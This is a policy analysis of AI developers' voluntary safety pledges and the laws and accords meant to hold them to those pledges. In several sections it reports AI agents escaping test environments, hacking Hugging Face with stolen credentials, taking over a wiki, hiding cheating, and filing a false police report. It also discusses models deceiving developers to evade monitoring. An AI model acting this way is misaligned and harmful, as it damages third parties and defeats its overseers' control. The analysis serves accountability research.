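The main argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone loses customers and revenue, while its competitors may build the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, so the public gains little safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they supported having the option of a pause, but only a joint one. Under the conditions the Future of Life Institute describes, several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify.

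Critics answer that a promise with this condition may never require anything. If five companies each promise to stop once the other four do, all five can keep their word without anyone stopping. The Future of Life Institute adds that the proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would judge. Its reviewers called Anthropic's retreat a "moving goalpost", said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and urged the company to reverse it. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges.

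A pause by one company could well achieve little, but this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and outsiders could reasonably have expected it to hold under competition. Anthropic made the change openly, which makes it harder to accuse the company of deception. The reviewers still gave it the best grade for safety frameworks, a B−. They valued the detail in its policy and its commitments to third-party audits.

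In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in three steps. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta argued for continued rapid development.

On 30 November Anthropic went further on its own. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

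These promises are narrower than the old pledge and mostly more precise, but outsiders can easily check only the one about releasing new models. They cannot see when a training run starts or whether researchers waited 14 days, and Anthropic itself judges when its filters are good enough. The promises are also much less burdensome than an open-ended pause. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

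### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct with 11 commitments for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, to find ways of monitoring who had adopted the code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the result, a standard questionnaire that opened in February 2025. Companies use it to report what they already do in seven areas, including risk assessment, security, transparency and the handling of incidents.

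Each organisation fills in the questionnaire itself, and the OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name. The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication. Participants can receive recognition under a Hiroshima brand, but this does not certify that they follow the code. Governments wrote the standard and anyone can read the answers, but no one checks them, and nothing happens to an organisation whose answers are poor.

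The OECD's list shows 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026, up to 30 November. Sixteen organisations reported in both years, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon reported only in 2025, and Meta and xAI have never reported. Most of the other organisations that reported are not frontier developers, and one of them is a Korean preparatory school that has reported twice.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (listed in OECD 2026). By the end of November about 20 of them had completed it. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those that had not. Anthropic had completed it, although it was not on the list. The OECD encouraged organisations to report by 1 September but accepts reports at any time, so those that pledged and have not reported are not formally late.

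### What the answers contained

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an analysis of the first 20 reports, found that large technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Some organisations that develop highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Several participants said that writing the report had helped internally by clarifying roles and improving communication between their technical, legal and executive teams.

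*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, cites reviewers who found the first round of Hiroshima reports high-level, inconsistent in scope, and hard to compare or verify. The second version of the questionnaire has different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that use AI, and more questions with fixed answers, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. But *Unmitigated?* points out that a company could still complete it without naming any risk it faces.

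Suppose a questionnaire asks three developers to describe how they test models before release, and all three write that they carry out rigorous internal and external testing. A reader cannot tell them apart. The same developers might look quite different if the questionnaire asked for specific facts (these answers are invented):

| Question | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
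| Did outsiders test the model before release? | Yes | Yes | No |
| For how many working days? | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Could they test it without its safeguards? | Yes | No | No |

Nobody would have verified these answers either, but a false "20" is specific enough for a former employee or one of the testers to contradict. *Unmitigated?* recommends a similar approach, in which companies report against a fixed list of controls and say which risk each one addresses. The 72 categories of practice in the US government's AI Risk Management Framework already provide one such list.

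### Whether public answers create peer pressure

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that it can be useful even if nobody verifies the answers. If all developers answer the same questions in public, customers and journalists can compare them, and no developer will want to look the worst. In its study of the first round, Brookings hoped the reports would let business customers compare AI products and help researchers identify best practices.

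The OECD reports that participants strongly objected to ranking the Hiroshima reports, because a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. This is a fair concern, and NASA removes names from pilots' reports for much the same reason. But publishing reports under companies' names without comparing them does little to protect candid companies or put pressure on careless ones.

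The record of companies that signed the Seoul commitments and appear in the AI Safety Index gives some indication of how well pressure has worked. The scores come from Wang and colleagues, the grades and framework information from the Future of Life Institute, and the reporting years from the OECD's list.

| Company | White House pledges, score for 2024 | Safety framework, mid-2026 | Hiroshima reports | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
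|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Published | 2025, 2026 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Published | 2025, 2026 | C |
| Google | 76.7% | Published | 2025, 2026 | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | Published | None | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | None | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | None | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | None | F |

The three companies that disclosed most under the White House pledges are also the three that report under the Hiroshima framework. Meta and xAI have not joined them after two rounds of reports. This suggests that the questionnaire mainly attracts companies already willing to disclose, though Z.ai had less reason to take part because China is not in the G7. The columns also overlap because the index counts Hiroshima reports and Seoul frameworks towards its grades.

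Some evidence does suggest that public rankings influence companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in its survey at first and that more than half now answer it. "It shows that they care," he said. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth. But xAI stopped answering the survey in the same year, and Meta updated its framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so the law may have prompted the improvement more than the ranking did.

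Peer pressure can also lower standards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its promises, the others have a commercial incentive to follow. Four leading developers weakened their pledges to pause, which fits this argument. Developers watch one another's public positions closely, and they can use a competitor's retreat to excuse their own as easily as they can follow its progress.

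Exposure by outsiders seems to have affected OpenAI more than comparison with its peers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in the institute's 2026 survey, that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. In July it disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls during training, in an incident involving the software platform Hugging Face. Early in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

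Later that month OpenAI promised to publish regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released the first six, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). In one case an unreleased model passed on instructions to conceal cheating on a task. OpenAI said the six reports did not cover every case it knew of and should not be taken as evidence of how often its models misbehave.

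## Laws that hold AI developers to their own safety frameworks

Several companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework never did, and those that did could ignore it. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since dealt with both problems without writing detailed safety rules of their own. Each company still decides what it will treat as too dangerous and how it will respond, but it must put this in writing and follow it, and the state can punish it if it doesn't.

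California's law requires the AI developers it covers to publish their safety frameworks, follow them and tell the truth about them. It doesn't ban the risky activities that the frameworks address. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a similar design in 1982 and called it enforced self-regulation. In his version, a regulator had to approve a company's rules before they took effect, a step that California's law leaves out.

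### What California requires companies to publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he described the new law as a blueprint for other states. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported enough to protect the public.

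The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore train one of the most capable models without having to publish a framework. It would still have to report serious incidents and could not legally lie about catastrophic risk.

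SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition doesn't cover harm that reaches users one at a time, even if it affects many of them.

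A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not set any thresholds itself. A company must also describe its approach to using third parties to assess its models, but the law does not require a minimum amount of outside testing.

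Companies must review their frameworks every year. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. A company can therefore drop a pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause unilaterally, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This makes it harder to break a promise quietly, because a company that skips a test it promised must either admit this in the report or write something misleading, which is a separate violation.

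### Reports to the Office of Emergency Services

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

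Only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a developer's loss of control over a model that then kills or injures someone. The fourth, which can apply before anyone is harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

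The public sees little of these reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals. Secrecy may encourage candour, as it does in NASA's system, but unlike NASA, the office keeps a record of which company filed each report, and the attorney general can pass the report to other state agencies or the federal government.

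SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their complaint. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to, for example, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Peach Bottom's sleeping operators were discovered because their coworkers spoke up, and an AI developer's staff are also the people most likely to know that a promised test never took place.

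### Penalties and the audits California dropped

A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement, or not following its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

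The ban on false statements is more specific than the general law against deceiving consumers. It covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether it follows its framework. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement was likely to affect a customer's purchase, a requirement that would make a case difficult for the FTC. A developer can defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. This defence applies only to statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework could still have to pay a penalty for breaking it.

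Nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows the framework. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed the audits to address opponents' concerns and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust which developers the law covers. The committee's earlier analysis listed the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups as opposed to the bill unless it was amended.

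### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. The version they had passed would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have judged a company's decision to release a model as well as its honesty. The amended act relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

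Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is largely modelled on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says has no equivalent in either state. The bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Airia (2026), a software vendor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

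| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

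Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since they are similar and developers sell the same models in every state. A company that must hire an auditor for Illinois will presumably have the auditor review the framework it uses everywhere.

Illinois requires the auditor to be independent, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers must "retain" the third party that audits their compliance with the act. This is the same commercial relationship that distorted audits in Gujarat. However, the state attorney general can punish developers for violations, which gives a careful auditor's findings more weight than the Gujarat reports had.

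Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to verification. How much an auditor can verify depends on how specific the developer's framework is. If the developer promises that two outside teams will each test a model for ten working days before release, an auditor can ask for the contracts and the access logs. With a promise of "appropriate external testing", the auditor can establish little more than that some testing took place.

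### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over wording arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore California law, by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. Such safeguards are meant to catch a model that pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

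OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for long periods without supervision. It said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project made its case by comparing the published framework with the published safety report on the model, without inside information. The law was meant to make that comparison possible. But the company that wrote the ambiguous sentence was also the first to say what it meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge could treat a safety framework the same way. SB 53 doesn't tell judges to do so, and the Midas Project could not ask a judge to decide,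 because only the attorney general can sue under the law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment meant to be isolated. AI agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said its AI had used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

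The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The company also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

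OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot". It promised more isolated test environments, tighter controls on agents and more spending on stopping misbehaviour quickly (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

SB 53 was the first American law written with losses of control over AI systems in mind, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the Office of Emergency Services, even though this is one of the best-documented cases. The company had lost control of its models, but a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in was a computer crime. It would count as a materialised catastrophic risk only if the damage exceeded $1 billion. The state's best argument would be that the models deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, which is a separate category of incident.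 The state would have to prove that the cause was deception and not a badly built test environment, and show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk.

### What California's lawsuit relies on

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco.

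The complaint's caption cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another statute as unfair competition, so a breach of SB 53 could support that claim. Public nuisance law deals with conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

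The California Attorney General bases the unfair competition claim on OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes (sealed environments) strong enough to hold them, and ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI removed protections from models during testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The FTC relies on the same reasoning in its deception cases.

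In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. It could make the same argument against a developer that had never published a framework or signed a pledge.

The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Under SB 53 the attorney general can obtain only a civil penalty, whereas this suit also asks the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Each defendant faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted one misleading assurance to each of a hypothetical one million customers, the maximum would be $5 billion.

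OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state has not published a list of them, and Bonta says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state described what it received as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

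OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. He added that it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general.

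Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, which may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably. That argument helps less against the charge of misleading the public, because a company that couldn't contain its agents should not have said that it could. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

Some non-profits are trying to bring similar claims themselves. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of letting agents act out of control. Their examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The Unfair Competition Law allows private suits, which SB 53's penalty clause does not. But a private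 plaintiff has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice, and an advocacy group may find that hard.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

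The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter writes its own framework, as in California, but has less freedom over the contents. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also define measurable levels of risk and state which levels the company finds acceptable.

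The signatory then sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office. Before releasing each model, the company also sends a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally also test the model. A company can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company chooses and pays the evaluators, but the AI Office reads their results.

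Companies also report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines ranging from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was injured. That category comes closer to what happened at Hugging Face than California's definition does, but the AI Act covers models that companies place on the EU market, and one of the two models involved was unreleased.

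The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that refuse are still bound by the AI Act. Signatories can point to the Code to show that they comply, and the Commission said it would focus on whether they follow it. Non-signers must show by other means that they meet the same duties, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's point by point, and the Commission warned that they might get more requests for information.

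The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office said that during that year it would treat signatories still putting the Code into practice as acting in good faith. The Commission can now demand documents and require access to a model to test it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

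Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion of turnover, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for one violation. The Commission can also consider whether a company adheres to the Code when setting a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign.

### Vague promises and costly lies

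Critics object that laws like SB 53 punish companies for making specific commitments. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing before every release, another promises "testing proportionate to the risk", and both release a model after three days of testing. The first has broken the law, but the second can argue that three days was proportionate. A lawyer would therefore advise both companies to use the vaguer wording in their next frameworks.

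A company can also write a precise framework that commits it to little, since California doesn't require strict thresholds. If a strict promise becomes inconvenient, the company can replace it and publish its reasons. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex fits the objection, because a single ambiguous sentence made it debatable whether there was a breach.

Supporters can reply that the law still removes the easiest way to evade a commitment, which is to make a strong promise, break it and say nothing. Developers must account for their tests in the release report, and their safety staff can report what they know to the attorney general. In the formula p × C > G, these rules mainly raise p.

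They do much less for C. If skipping a test saved a developer $5 million, California's maximum penalty for one breach would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A breach, a misleading statement about it and a defective release report might count as three violations, but the penalties would total at most $3 million. The law would deter such a company only if the penalty led to something worse, such as lost customers or a suit like the one OpenAI now faces.

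The objection is also weaker where someone can judge the framework itself. The AI Office can tell a developer that its measures don't satisfy the AI Act, so vague wording is a risk for the company as well as a protection. Neither California's attorney general nor an Illinois auditor checking compliance has a comparable power to reject a framework for being too lenient. New York's legislators first passed a rule that would have let a court do something close to that, but later dropped it.

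## The US model review scheme and the White House accord of 2026

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers by statute, but Congress has passed no comparable law. The federal government relies instead on two formally voluntary arrangements. Developers let the government examine their most capable models before release, and six companies promised in September 2026 to have outsiders check their safety controls.

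### From testing agreements to the June order

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The institute could tell a developer what it found but could not delay a release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024) reports that publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The report came out four weeks after Anthropic released the model.

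Developers had reasons to take part even without threats. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no company can match. A developer that wants to know whether its model would help a weapons maker can therefore learn more from the government's tests than from its own.

In 2026 the administration sought more from developers, with a draft executive order that would have given the government access to models 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives but cancelled, telling reporters that nothing should get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). Industry figures had also objected, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, according to PPC Land's *Trump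 signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Trump signed a softer version on 2 June without a ceremony. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the access period had shrunk to a month. The order calls for a "voluntary framework" and disclaims any licensing requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order mainly as a way to protect government computer systems and critical infrastructure.

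### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

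Export control laws let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad, whether or not the company has promised anything. Congress designed them to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, not to decide which products Americans may use. But a developer serves customers in many countries through the same website, so a restriction on foreign access can disrupt its business everywhere.

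The framework resembles licensing because developers who expect the government to withdraw an unapproved model will wait for approval. But licensing would be easier on developers in other ways, since applicants normally know the criteria, get a decision with reasons and can appeal. The administration has published no criteria for its framework, so developers can't be sure in advance what approval requires.

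### Whether the promise or the threat did the binding

The June episode gives developers a reason to cooperate that has little to do with keeping their word, because the government might withdraw their models if they refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model earns $20 million a day and that government testing delays it by ten days. Refusing the test would save the developer $200 million. The government would notice the refusal at once but might not act. If it withdrew the model for 19 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were unavailable, the developer would lose $380 million. Refusing would still pay unless the chance of a withdrawal was above 53 percent. If the developer also lost customers worth $620 million to competitors, a 20 percent chance would be enough to deter it from refusing.

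This resembles the position of nuclear operators, who cooperated with INPO under a regulator, the NRC, that could close their plants. But the NRC had published rules and a statutory duty to protect the public. Here, the threat pushes developers to do whatever the administration wants at the time, which may differ from what they promised the public. If officials lost interest in testing, developers would have much less reason to continue it.

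The threat doesn't fully explain the companies' cooperation, because Anthropic and OpenAI accepted testing almost two years before the withdrawal. They also don't always do what officials ask. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes how the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research after they had found weaknesses. Their joint statement of 5 December announced tighter access to the findings and new safeguards, but no pause. The two companies may have judged that the government was unlikely to punish them. After meeting them on 3 December, the White House repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (CNA, 2026).

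### What secrecy costs outsiders

The government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government kept the resulting framework private and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. On 9 September, in a letter released by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework and his administration to develop it openly. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

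Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a new model on sale passed the government's tests, failed them and went on sale anyway, or was never covered. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the government treats competitors alike. A start-up that was not at the August meeting may not know what officials expect until they object to its model. If a developer quietly stops cooperating, customers and journalists have no published promise to hold it to, so any consequence has to come from the government.

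Some of this could reasonably be kept secret, because developers could train their models to pass published test questions, and a hostile state could use detailed results to find the model most useful for hacking. Those risks do not justify hiding which models are covered, who decides, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the outcome. The PCAOB withholds some of its criticisms of audit firms but publishes the standards it applies.

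### The six signatories

The second arrangement is a one-page public document. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", named with the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of artificial intelligence. The signatories were the chief executives Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both their companies had signed the 2023 pledges.

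The signing followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. It also followed Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, but the accord contains no promise to slow down.

### The accord's four layers

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. The first layer is internal controls, under which each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This covers the attack on Hugging Face more directly than California's SB 53 does, because it applies during training and does not depend on anyone being injured. But the accord sets no level of danger at which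 a company must stop.

The second layer is an internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed. This is a first-party check, and its value depends on whether the team can overrule the people who want to release the model. OpenAI had such a team when the Future of Life Institute reviewed the company, but OpenAI's leaders could override the team's advice.

Under the third layer, a company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", so hiring either would meet the commitment. An auditor might read the log of alarms and interview the staff who answered them, while an evaluator might try to get the model to attack a computer network. The outsider is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended. If a company decides to review one in every thousand of its agents' sessions, and does so, its control is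 operating as intended even if a break-in occurs in a session it didn't review.

The last layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside checkers and makes sure the company fixes the problems. This gives auditors a way around a chief executive who ignores bad news. INPO's president had to find his own way around one at Peach Bottom. According to the National Law Review, the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. Directors can also be weak overseers of a founder who has the power to replace them, as Zuckerberg does at Meta through his majority of the shareholder votes.

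### "Believe" and "should"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the government committee that reviews foreign investments, disagrees in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, his committee's agreements with companies had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He objects that the accord's signatories only "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. He says a government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody can prove them false.

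Martin is right about that sentence, but a later one is firmer. It ends with the statement that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A customer could reasonably take this as a promise, which matters if the FTC ever treats a broken commitment as deception.

His stronger argument is about money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 while its revenue grew more than tenfold to $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' report on a leaked share prospectus. Such a company will spend its next dollar on a more capable model unless safety failures cost it more than racing ahead earns. The accord does not reduce G, the gain from racing ahead, in the condition p × C > G.

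The companies explicitly promised to meet regularly and set standards together. Antitrust law can limit such cooperation, as it did under Responsible Care. Amodei had asked the government to waive antitrust rules for work on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could signal that enforcers will not act against such cooperation, but the accord contains no waiver.

### The dates agreed in December

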